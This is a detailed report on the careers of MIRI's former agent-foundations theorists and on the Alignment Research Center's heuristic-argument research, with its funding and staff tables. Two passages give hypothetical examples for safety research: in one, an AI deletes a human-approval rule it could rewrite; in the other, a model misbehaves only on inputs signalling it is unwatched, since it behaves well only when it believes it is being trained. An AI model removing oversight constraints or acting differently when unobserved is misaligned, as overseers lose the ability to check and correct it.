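# Where theory-oriented alignment researchers went after MIRI withdrew from research, 2018–2026

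## MIRI's withdrawal from research and how to trace its effect on people

For roughly a decade, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was the main employer of mathematicians working on the foundations of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend for them. Between late 2020 and 2024, MIRI scaled down most of its research and turned to public communication and policy, and at the end of June 2024 it parted with its Agent Foundations team. Over the same years, AI companies, a British government institute and nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center hired people for mathematical work on alignment. A new nonprofit named Resolution began doing so in June 2026. Some of these organisations' staff may have come out of MIRI's tradition, some straight from mathematics or physics departments,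 and some from alignment jobs elsewhere. Telling these groups apart requires establishing what MIRI's theorists did, when they stopped doing it there, and whom to count.

### What MIRI's theorists worked on

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised reasoning and goal-directed agents, largely independent of how engineers build current AI systems. *Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), introduces the field's problems through two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and she is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is also made of the same parts as everything else there, and she has to reason about her own choices as part of that world.

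Standard theories of rational action describe Alexei. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment it might be interacting with, but it is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any of them. Agent foundations is largely the search for a comparable theory of Emmy.

Things go wrong even in a simple case, the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent looks for proofs that "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

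One would expect it to take the ten. Given enough time to search, it takes the five. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0", and suppose that P had a proof. The agent would find the proof and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, because the five does pay 5. The second half would be true as well, because logic counts any conditional with a false first part as true, and the agent does not take the ten. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's own proof system can establish that much. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, supplies the last step:

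□(□P → P) → □P

Here □ means "it is provable that". If a system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P, then it can prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five because it concludes that the ten would have paid nothing.

More thinking does not help, because the longer search found the bad proof. Probabilities do not help much either. An agent certain that it will not take the ten gives that action probability zero, so the expected payoff of taking it is zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as one case of the wider problem of reasoning about an action when enough self-knowledge would show that one will not take it. Their survey covers several other problems, including how an agent could trust a successor much smarter than itself.

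In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called the aim of this work "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. The work was meant to give the eventual builders of advanced AI a clear view of the problem rather than a blueprint.

Machine-learning alignment theory is also mathematics, but it studies trained systems and the procedures that train them. MIRI did a little of it. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the researcher Evan Hubinger describes a year spent partly on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and partly on comparing alignment proposals using computational complexity, the theory of how hard problems are to solve. Experimental alignment work relies mainly on evidence from training, testing or inspecting actual models. For example,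 a theorist might prove that the honest side of a debate wins under certain assumptions about the judge, while an experimenter would have two models debate and count how often the judge gets the answer right. An experimenter could do much less with the five-and-ten problem, because the result is a theorem about any agent of a design that hardly anyone builds.

A mathematician can move from agent foundations to machine-learning theory and still use logic, probability and complexity theory without much trouble. Believing in the new work may be harder. Soares thought in 2018 that even great progress on making existing systems robust would leave an advanced AI built on similar principles too opaque to align. Someone who shared that view and then took a job studying neural networks had either changed their mind or decided there was no time for anything else.

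### The sequence of changes, 2013 to 2024

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which planned to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky dropped that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. According to the strategy update MIRI posted on 4 January 2024, it focused from about 2006 to 2012 mainly on building communities concerned with existential risk and with better reasoning.

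Agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013. By April of that year, MIRI had already changed its name and handed its rationality training and annual Singularity Summit to other organisations, and it now decided to do less public outreach and move its research towards mathematics (MIRI, 2013). Its first research agenda followed in 2014.

From 2017 to 2020, MIRI focused mainly on a second line of work, while agent foundations continued in parallel. The most ambitious part of this second line was a search for new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure used to train today's neural networks. MIRI's staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. According to Soares, this made the research easier to scale because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas MIRI had previously known how to use only a rather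 unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results by default, so outsiders cannot tell from the papers alone who did what in those years.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the main project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the domain or the theory. MIRI reported at the time that some of the project's staff were leaving for different work, while others were trying to rescue the project or moving on to new experiments. A search for former MIRI researchers that covers only departures from June 2024 onwards will miss the people who left earlier.

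Over the next two years the Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to enlarge it. In the January 2024 update MIRI turned to policy and set out three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad public, and a continuing portfolio of research, which would likely rank below the other two. MIRI said it made the change partly because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, though staff members differed in how much hope they had left. It had also found the public and policymakers more receptive to warnings of extinction since the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated the new order of priorities.

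In a footnote to the January update, staff member Lisa Thiergart disagreed, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that its experience in agent foundations could feed into theoretical frameworks for safety standards. Soares and Yudkowsky had moved far in the other direction. Another footnote records their view that people should find ways to enhance their cognitive ability before attempting technical alignment at all.

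MIRI has given different dates for its withdrawal from research. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, which leaves out its original plan to accelerate AI and its years of community building. MIRI (2024) put the start of the cutback in late 2020 and 2021 and the start of the pivot in 2023. The 2024 account fits the documents from the time better.

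### The parting of June 2024

MIRI announced the end of the Agent Foundations team in a newsletter. The team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. MIRI said it made the decision because Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI did not say how much time they had in mind, but in an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median expectation was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years, and the mean was 14.6 years.

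Senior leadership had considered keeping the team by giving it a different focus or by making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under the second option, MIRI would have lent the group its legal status and handled its money, and the group would have run on restricted funding (money donors earmark for it). MIRI decided against both options and did not say why.

A lack of money seems an unlikely explanation. At the end of 2024 MIRI expected to hold reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and it was hiring for its communications and technical governance teams.

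When the newsletter appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI development would not at least sponsor the research that a pause was supposed to make time for. Someone on MIRI's side replied that its leadership did not have enough combined hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but personally thought it was good on balance that the field existed. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but changed their mind after talking to the team and concluded that the researchers would do better in their own organisation than in one with little hope for their work. That reader was already helping the researchers find a fiscal sponsor, and noted that the group had not yet settled on a leader or an agenda.

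MIRI described the event as "parting ways," but that August Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He still had no salary or grant at the time.

In December 2025 MIRI said that it still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research. One former staff member has said that technical work never stopped, but became a much smaller part of what MIRI does. "Withdrawal" therefore accurately describes MIRI's priorities and the Agent Foundations team, but not all of its staff.

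### Absorbed researchers, newcomers and transfers

The newer theory programs could have drawn their researchers from three groups: people from MIRI, people who already worked on alignment but had done little agent foundations, and people new to the field. The same newsletter that announced the parting also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, a group formed to solve alignment within four years, after both of its leaders left. So in mid-2024, experienced alignment researchers from outside agent foundations might also have been looking for new posts. If a program hired five people from an AI company's alignment team, a count that separated only MIRI's people from new recruits would put those five among the new recruits, even though they had only changed employers within the field.

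Three categories avoid the mistake:

- An absorbed researcher is someone whose main work had been agent foundations and who then took a research post in a machine-learning theory program.
- A newcomer is someone whose first sustained alignment work was in the program that hired them, usually after training in mathematics, physics or computer science.
- A transfer is someone who already worked on machine-learning alignment and had not mainly done agent foundations.

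This report classifies people by the work they did rather than by their employer. Hubinger's 2020 projects at MIRI were mostly about machine-learning alignment, so a job at MIRI that year does not by itself make someone an agent-foundations researcher. The engineers who joined for the 2017 program are harder to classify. Soares called that work continuous with agent foundations in spirit, but someone who spent three years building software in Haskell was not necessarily working on the theory.

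An invented career shows how the rule works. A logician spends three years at MIRI on decision theory, then eighteen months at an AI company running experiments on debate, before a government institute hires her to prove theorems about debate. She counts as an absorbed researcher because she spent most of her time in alignment on agent foundations. A short staff biography might mention only her job at the company, which would make her look like a transfer. She would be a transfer if she had spent eighteen months at MIRI and three years at the company. If she had come to the institute straight from a doctorate, with one summer at MIRI, she would be a newcomer, since a summer is not sustained work. If she had spent two years at each, the rule would give no clear answer, and it would be better to report her case as unclear.

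Even when everyone is in the right category, it is easy to confuse the share of MIRI's theorists who joined a given program with the share of that program's staff who came from agent foundations. Suppose MIRI had ten theorists and four joined a program with forty researchers. They would be forty per cent of MIRI's theorists but only ten per cent of the program's staff. The first figure makes the program look like MIRI's successor, although it would be much the same without them. If instead a single theorist started a group with one other person, the shares would be ten per cent and fifty per cent.

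The two shares count slightly different groups of people. Some agent-foundations researchers never held a staff post at MIRI, so they belong in the second share but not the first. The first share depends on whether "MIRI's theorists" includes research associates such as Stuart Armstrong, who held that role in 2020 while employed at the Future of Humanity Institute. It also depends on whether the count covers only the team that left in June 2024 or everyone who had done agent foundations at MIRI since 2018. These choices matter because in a group as small as five, one person's next job changes the share by twenty percentage points.

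## Where MIRI's own theorists went

No MIRI theorist is known to have moved from agent foundations to a position in a machine-learning theory program, but the public record covers only three people in any detail: Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, and Vanessa Kosoy, a close associate of MIRI who now leads a small group. All three continued much the same kind of theory, funded by grants or donations. Scott Garrabrant also planned to work independently, but a search found no later position.

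MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) came out on 14 June, about two weeks before the team left. The researchers already knew something was coming, since the discussions behind the decision took up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year, but they had no new institution to go to. One reader on LessWrong asked how Garrabrant and Demski were "going to eat". Another reader, who was already looking for a fiscal sponsor, thought sponsorship would probably work out for most of the team. They expected an umbrella organisation at first, with each researcher pursuing their own agenda, and hoped it would later grow into a more organised team.

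### Demski's first two years outside MIRI

Demski had been out of work for a little over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He had applied for grants and looked for jobs, but did not name the employers. Several people, including some at MIRI, had told him he would do better to continue roughly as before than to change direction, and he mainly expected to keep working on agent foundations. He wanted to publish more openly than he had at MIRI, but said this might depend on his "future employer".

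In the meantime Demski set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters make regular payments. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea that people who valued the work would pay for it directly, so that he would not have to keep justifying it in grant applications. The highest tier was at first $50 a month. One reader suggested adding a tier at $10,000 a month, enough to pay a full researcher's salary. Reaching that amount at $50 would have taken 200 supporters, which another reader said was a lot to ask of such a small community. Demski added a $500 tier, and someone promptly took it, but he would have needed twenty such supporters to reach $10,000. A third reader recommended Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, because donations there were tax-deductible for Americans.

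Demski was still looking for funding that autumn. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he announced that he would mentor unpaid at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program running from January to April 2025. He had some funding options under consideration.

The project he offered them was the tiling problem, which he regards as his main research program. A property tiles if an agent that has it will avoid changing it when given the chance to modify itself. Suppose an AI system must ask a person before spending more than $1,000, but can rewrite its own code. If it expects to achieve more of its goals without this rule, it will delete the rule, so the rule doesn't tile. Demski argues that this matters even if nobody intends to let the system rewrite its own code, because people who rely on a constraint the system would remove if it could are effectively fighting the system.

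The hard part is trust, because an agent deciding whether to create something smarter than itself cannot work out in advance everything its successor would do. It has to rely on general grounds, such as knowing the successor's goals. In research at MIRI, Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a way for agents that reason with probabilities to hold beliefs about themselves and similar agents. Their device, the reflective oracle, assumes a kind of computation that can foresee the output of any computation, including itself. This solves the problem of self-reference but makes trust too easy, since an agent with such foresight can predict its successor in detail and does not need to rely on general grounds.

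Logical induction, mainly Garrabrant's work, is more realistic. It assigns probabilities to the results of calculations that an agent has no time to finish. Demski credits "Sam", presumably Eisenstat, with a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction, and hoped to improve on that result.

Demski knew of nobody besides himself who still worked on tiling. He attributed this partly to timelines. Tiling results were far from offering concrete advice that was not already obvious, and researchers who expect advanced AI soon have a reason to work on something else. His remark is evidence that tiling research had nearly died out, but it is much weaker evidence about where the researchers went, since someone can stop working on tiling and stay in agent foundations, as Eisenstat did.

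A reader of the same post argued for work closer to machine-learning theory. Researchers could assume that the learning procedure stays fixed while the system it produces becomes very powerful, and look for arguments short of proof that training would converge on something safe. Demski was pessimistic. He argued that without knowing what algorithm a trained system is running, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also thought that knowing what the system converges to would not be enough, because interesting learning systems would take too long to converge. So Demski had intellectual reasons for staying where he was, apart from what jobs were available.

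He had moved away from parts of MIRI's older approach, though. He had lost interest in tiling results built on Löb's theorem, which is also behind the five-and-ten problem, and he now preferred probabilistic results about the whole system to proofs that every action satisfies some safety condition.

In 2025, Demski obtained grants and donations to continue his research through 2025 and 2026, at an agreed price for each year. He has not published a full list of funders or amounts, but he has said that the money would last beyond 2026. In January 2026 he opened his Manifund project to donations for 2027. He had hoped that Patreon might spare him from reporting to funders, but he also reported on how he had used the earlier money, mainly because Manifund had prompted him for an update.

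Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov joined Demski's AI Safety Camp project. If each worked the ten hours a week the camp asked for, they contributed about 600 hours in total, or roughly a third of one person's working year. Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors of "Understanding Trust", a paper Demski had drafted in 2024 for the ILIAD conference on mathematical alignment research.

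That paper treats self-modification as a special class of actions that always work and whose effects the agent knows. His paper for the 2025 conference, "Communication & Trust", drops this assumption. The agent can now assign any action some chance of disrupting its computation. For example, a robot that walks close to a ledge might fall and damage its processor, and the theory can treat that risk the same way as a deliberate rewrite of the robot's code. Demski considers the second paper an incremental improvement on the first.

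He also wrote a post every day in November 2025 at Inkhaven, a writing residency, and began to release recordings of his weekly meetings, which had continued after the camp ended. He did so much work in public partly because secretive research at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He thought the lack of feedback slowed research down a great deal, contrary to some views at MIRI. He also lived on donations and needed donors to know what he was doing. One Patreon supporter said they had signed up because his writing had taught them things that affected their own research.

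Demski's case shows that an established agent-foundations researcher could make a living without an employer, at least for two years. Without the support an employer had provided, he had to get through the second half of 2024 without secure funding, spend research time looking for it, and find collaborators through a program that did not pay him. He called Patreon an attempt at "the obvious" rather than a plan, and he had years of public writing behind him when he asked strangers for money. A less well-known researcher would probably have found all of this harder.

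### The grants that kept others in the field

In its 2025 grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. That would pay one person for almost five years at $10,000 a month, the figure Demski's reader took to be a researcher's salary, though Eisenstat may well be spending it on more than one person.

Half of the money for Eisenstat's program was to go through MIRI and half through Ashgro, a charity that holds grants for projects without charitable status. A year earlier, in 2024, MIRI had declined to be the Agent Foundations team's fiscal sponsor. The date when Eisenstat left MIRI's staff is not known, and he may never have left completely. MIRI's objection may also have been to sponsoring the whole team rather than to every member's work.

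Eisenstat was still doing theory in September 2026. In *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (2026), he looks for a theory of why people learn language from each other and why different neural networks come to represent the world in partly similar ways. His model uses latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly but that help explain what people do observe. For example, if some thermometers are inside a house and others are in the garden, the heating affects only the indoor readings, while a cold front affects all of them. Eisenstat likewise tells latent variables apart by the observed variables they contribute to, and studies what follows under certain assumptions from information theory.

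The talk has much in common with his earlier paper on how concepts form. In *Condensation* (2025), Demski compared that theory with the work of John Wentworth, an independent researcher who also studies when it makes sense to posit latent variables. Demski has since said that Eisenstat's theory gives him most of his hope for a mathematical description of agency or alignment that survives a change of concepts. The theory is still agent foundations, because it applies to any learner and any data. But some of the evidence it has to explain now comes from neural networks, so it is closer to machine-learning alignment theory than tiling is.

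The same SFF round included two grants to the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design, both to go through Ashgro. The network resembles the umbrella organisation the LessWrong reader had predicted, but there is no confirmation that it is the same project or that it pays anyone from the old MIRI team. SFF also recommended $140,000 for Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

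These four recommendations total $977,000, a little under three per cent of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in the round. SFF warned that some recommendations might never become grants.

MIRI's team had closed once Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in it, but an agent-foundations project could do well at SFF even if most of the evaluators had given up on the field. SFF's process is designed to generally favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Twelve evaluators, divided among three panels, estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, then revised their estimates after discussion. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, rated in a similar way how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator, and could adjust the final amounts.

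Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were both evaluators in 2025. They sat on the six-member main panel, which recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's $593,000. SFF published totals for each panel but not for each evaluator, so it is not clear what Soares thought of the program. The main panel recommended less for the other three projects, with $43,000 for AFFINE's technical research, $47,000 for CORAL and nothing for AFFINE's algorithm design. Across all four projects, the three-member "Freedom" panel recommended $427,000, compared with the main panel's $341,000.

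Other independent researchers also turned to SFF for funding. It recommended $258,000 for Wentworth, who counts as an agent-foundations researcher but not as one of MIRI's theorists. SFF had already awarded an advance of $210,000, slightly more than the amount its panels settled on, to James Payor, whose lemma Demski hopes can replace Löb's theorem in the study of cooperation. Whether Payor counts as one of MIRI's former theorists is unconfirmed. One MIRI staff member, who turned to technical alignment full time in January 2026 and left MIRI soon afterwards, was also independent and waiting to hear about an application to SFF. It would be unwise to count these cases as separate signs of demand for agent foundations, since the same donor funds or would fund all of them.

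Kosoy has more sources of funding. Her salary comes through the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit that works mainly on AI policy. ALTER reported in mid-2026 that she and her research team had funding until about the end of 2027 from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and from two British public bodies, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In June 2024, when MIRI parted with its team, ALTER was already trying to help other researchers in mathematical AI find a way forward, and it had high hopes for ARIA's new funding.

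UK AISI, a government institute, funds Kosoy's agent-foundations research through a grant but does not employ her. She agreed to mentor fellows in a 2026 summer program and said that exceptional ones might get a paid fellowship at CORAL afterwards, if there was money for it.

Machine-learning theory has attracted far more money than this. In August 2023 Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, and three other regrantors (people who give away a funder's money at their own discretion) gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of neural networks. Hubinger did not join the group. According to Manifund, Timaeus later merged with Resolution and secured a grant of $160 million. The four agent-foundations recommendations in SFF's 2025 round total about 0.6 per cent of that.

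### How many joined a machine-learning theory program

In the table, "not known" means that a search of public sources did not find the information, and "not checked" means that no search was made.

| Name | Role at or near MIRI | Departure | Next post | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Agent Foundations team | End of June 2024 | Independent researcher, according to MIRI's announcement | Not known | MIRI |
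| Abram Demski | Agent Foundations team | End of June 2024 | Independent researcher | Independent, with funding for all of 2026 | *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*; his own later statements |
| Sam Eisenstat | Theorist | Not known | Eisenstat Research Program, by 2025 | Still doing theory; affiliation not known | SFF; Eisenstat |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Close associate | Not known | Leads CORAL, with a salary through ALTER | The same, with funding to about the end of 2027 | ALTER |
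| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| Jessica Taylor | Worked on reflective oracles | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | *Seeking Collaborators* |
| Andrew Critch | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| Evan Hubinger | Researcher in 2020, mostly on machine-learning alignment | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | MIRI's 2020 update |

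Of the eight researchers counted, none is confirmed to have moved from agent foundations into a machine-learning theory post. Demski and Kosoy clearly did not, and Eisenstat probably did not. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Taylor, Critch and LaVictoire might have, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to five. Anyone who left before 2018 is a comparison case and would drop out of the count. Hubinger is not counted because of the kind of work he did at MIRI.

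Counting only confirmed members of the team that left in June 2024 does little to establish what share joined a machine-learning theory program. Garrabrant and Demski are the only confirmed members. Demski did not join such a program, so the share is either zero or one half, depending on what Garrabrant is doing now.

A count of zero also doesn't mean that the programs rejected MIRI's theorists. No public record shows a program rejecting any of them, but rejected applicants rarely announce it and employers almost never do, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that none were rejected. Demski is the only one of the four known to have looked for a job after leaving. One of the programs may have rejected him, but it is just as possible that he never applied to any, given the advice he had received and his doubts about that style of research.

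Further indirect evidence suggests that the others did not apply. MIRI's announcement that the team would work independently sounds like a plan made with its members. Eisenstat and Kosoy each ended up with their own funded program, and would have had to give up control of their research to join someone else's. But people also become independent because they did not get the job they wanted, and the grants alone do not show whether they looked for a job first.

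Demski has moved a little towards machine learning without changing employer. In January 2026 he wrote up some ideas in that area and soon found someone interested in trying experiments based on them.

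## The Alignment Research Center: theory about neural networks

Of the nine people whom public sources name as researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), none is known to have come from agent foundations. Four came from mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and three had already worked on machine-learning alignment. The backgrounds of the other two are unconfirmed. ARC had seemed the most likely of the newer theory programs to take in MIRI's theorists, because both organisations are in Berkeley, ARC's work is mostly theoretical, and its founder, Paul Christiano, had worked with MIRI's researchers on reflective oracles.

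### From hidden knowledge to heuristic arguments

ARC's original problem was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has inferred even when its ordinary output does not show it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account of two weeks there, gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict that the footage will look normal, even if it has also inferred that a robbery is under way. Training such a model to answer questions honestly is hard because the people who grade its answers see only the footage, so they would give the same marks to a model that describes the footage and one that describes what is happening in the vault.

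The Alignment Research Center rejects a proposed algorithm as soon as its researchers can think of a plausible way it could eventually fail. This lets them discard most ideas without writing any code, though they may miss methods that would work because of some structure real models happen to have. The work requires skill at constructing counterexamples, which complexity theorists have, but little experience training large models.

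By 2023 most of the team's effort was going into heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument is a reasoned estimate of how a computation behaves, which falls short of proof and which its author may have to revise on noticing more structure. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). When nobody knows of a connection between two quantities X and Y, one estimates the average of their product by multiplying their averages. The exact rule has one more term:

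E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The presumption of independence sets the covariance, Cov(X, Y), to zero until someone gives a reason to change it.

Pairs of primes that differ by two show how such an estimate can be improved. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about 0.52 per cent of the time. But every prime of that size is odd, and if n is odd then so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate to 1.05 per cent. Accounting for divisibility by three lowers it to 0.79 per cent, because n and n + 2 can both be prime only if n leaves a remainder of two when divided by three. Doing the same for larger primes gives about 0.69 per cent. This agrees well with actual counts, although nobody has proved even that there are infinitely many such pairs.

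ARC wanted a general procedure that could do this for any computation, including a neural network. But someone could push the estimate almost anywhere by choosing corrections selectively, even if each correction was true. A second ARC paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), explored one safeguard, the principle that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

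In the summer of 2023, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* described the framework as a combination of formal proof and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts that people can understand. A formal proof gives certainty and can be checked by a computer, while the conclusions of interpretability remain open to revision and a person has to judge them. A formal heuristic argument would be open to revision, but a computer could check it. If such an argument explained why a model does well on its training data, it could flag new inputs on which the model does well for some other reason. In the bank example, the model predicts normal footage both on an ordinary day and on the day of the robbery, but the explanation for the ordinary day would not cover the robbery.

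All this depends on there being an explanation to find. ARC's confidence in the agenda rests partly on a conjecture it formulated in 2023, which Neyman has written about. The conjecture concerns random circuits that scramble strings of bits. Roughly one million 30-bit strings end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should turn about a thousand of them into strings that also end in ten zeros. A circuit that did this to none of them would be an enormous coincidence, with a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Roughly stated, the conjecture is that every such circuit has a reasonably short explanation that an efficient procedure can check, and that the same procedure would not accept a false explanation for most ordinary circuits. This is a problem in theoretical computer science that one could work on without thinking about AI.

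### Estimating better than random sampling

Neyman wrote that ARC made faster conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. He attributed most of this to a more specific goal, which was to learn more about a network's outputs by analysing how it works than by running it on random inputs.

A single artificial neuron shows the difference between estimating an average by sampling and calculating it. Suppose the neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and its inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.06, and making the estimate ten times more accurate takes a hundred times as many inputs. Working out the integral gives the exact average, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without running the neuron.

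The calculation is much harder for a whole network. Neurons in the first layer share inputs, so their outputs are correlated, and the next layer adds those outputs together. If the estimate treats them as independent, errors build up from layer to layer, but tracking every correlation soon takes more computation than sampling would. Researchers therefore have to decide which correlations matter, as statistical physicists do when they study large numbers of interacting particles.

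ARC's matching sampling principle holds that we should be able to learn at least as much about a model from mechanistic analysis as from sampling. Christiano's bolder version is that, on any problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with additional computing power than the best empirical method does. This matters mainly for safety, because sampling is impractical for ruling out very rare failures. Being 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in a million inputs takes about three million trials without a failure. Showing the same for a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would take about 3 × 10³⁰ trials, or roughly 95 trillion years at a billion trials a second. Someone or something would also have to judge whether each output was harmful.

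*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a way round this. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three conditions, A, B and C, and that each has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. In general,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

If the conditions are independent, the last two terms are P(B) and P(C), so the joint probability is below 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰.

Now suppose that one input in 10¹² contains some cue that nobody is checking the model, and that this cue sets off all three conditions at once. It adds only 10⁻¹² to each separate probability, so all three can still be below 10⁻¹⁰, and measuring them one at a time wouldn't reveal a problem. But the joint probability is now at least 10⁻¹², which is 10¹⁸ times higher than the estimate. A widely used model might handle a billion requests a day, or about 10¹² in under three years. In that time one should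 expect about one catastrophe, although the original estimate made even one extremely unlikely. Without independence, the three separate figures guarantee only that the joint probability is below 10⁻¹⁰, and it could be almost that high if the conditions always occurred together.

Multiplying the probabilities is therefore easy, and most of the work would go into showing that the three conditions are independent, or how strongly they are correlated, and that a catastrophe requires all three. A model that behaves well only when it believes it is being trained would probably show such correlations, since that one belief would affect many parts of its behaviour at once.

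The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still far from doing this for a large model. In 2026, it launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks, whose weights have not been trained. Trained networks are harder. In August 2026, Christiano said that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest ones, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, its collection of very small trained networks, would be a huge milestone. A commenter claimed to have calculated the exact accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo model from its weights, but outsiders could not check the claim because the code was private.

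### Nine researchers and two versions of a team page

ARC had two researchers in early 2022. By the summer of 2023 Christiano was leading a theory team with two other permanent members, Xu and Jacob Hilton, and up to three temporary ones. Christiano later left for posts in the US government, and Hilton ran ARC.

ARC's team page in May 2026 listed six researchers: Hilton, Neyman, Victor Lecomte, George Robinson, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Another version of the page lists five: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wu and Winer. One search index dates that version to December 2025. If that date is right, Christiano left and Neyman and Robinson arrived in the first months of 2026.

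That date must be wrong. Hilton was executive director in December 2025, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile on the site of MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and he was still ARC's president in May 2026. On 20 September 2026, the five-name version of ARC's list gave both titles to Christiano, who had announced his return in early August. So Christiano came back between May and September, and Neyman and Robinson were no longer on the list.

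Robinson had left ARC by August, when MATS's *George Robinson* (2026) described him as an independent researcher in London who was still working on heuristic arguments and offering to supervise others.

Neyman's case is less clear. He probably left during the summer of 2026. His website still gave ARC as his employer on 27 July, but in August MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* (2026) listed all five researchers on the September list as mentors and did not include him. However, he has not announced a departure, and because the September list covers only full-time researchers, he may just have reduced his hours.

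The table sorts the nine by their work before ARC. Most of the biographical details come from MATS, while Neyman and Christiano describe their careers on their own sites.

| Researcher | Earlier field | Alignment work before ARC | Known time at ARC | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Statistical learning theory | Led language-model alignment at OpenAI | Founded it in 2021; returned in August 2026 | Transfer |
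| Mark Xu | Not known | Not known | There in 2023; not listed in May 2026 | Not known |
| Jacob Hilton | Set theory | At OpenAI | There by 2023 and in September 2026 | Transfer |
| Eric Neyman | Theoretical computer science | None known | Intern in 2022; listed in May 2026 but not in September | Newcomer |
| Victor Lecomte | Computational complexity | None known | Listed in May and September 2026 | Newcomer |
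| George Robinson | Algebraic number theory | None known | Listed in May 2026; left by August | Newcomer |
| Wilson Wu | Not known | Interpretability | Listed in May and September 2026 | Transfer |
| Mike Winer | Statistical physics | None known | Listed in May and September 2026 | Newcomer |
| David Matolcsi | Not known | Not known | Former researcher; dates not known | Not known |

Wu had worked on applications of singular learning theory and on compact proofs, which are short formal guarantees about how well a network performs. Lecomte's classification as a newcomer is the least certain, because MATS says only that he moved into AI safety research after his doctorate at Stanford, and he may have done some of that research elsewhere before joining ARC. Christiano doesn't count as an absorbed researcher, although he worked with MIRI's researchers, because his main job before ARC was aligning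 language models.

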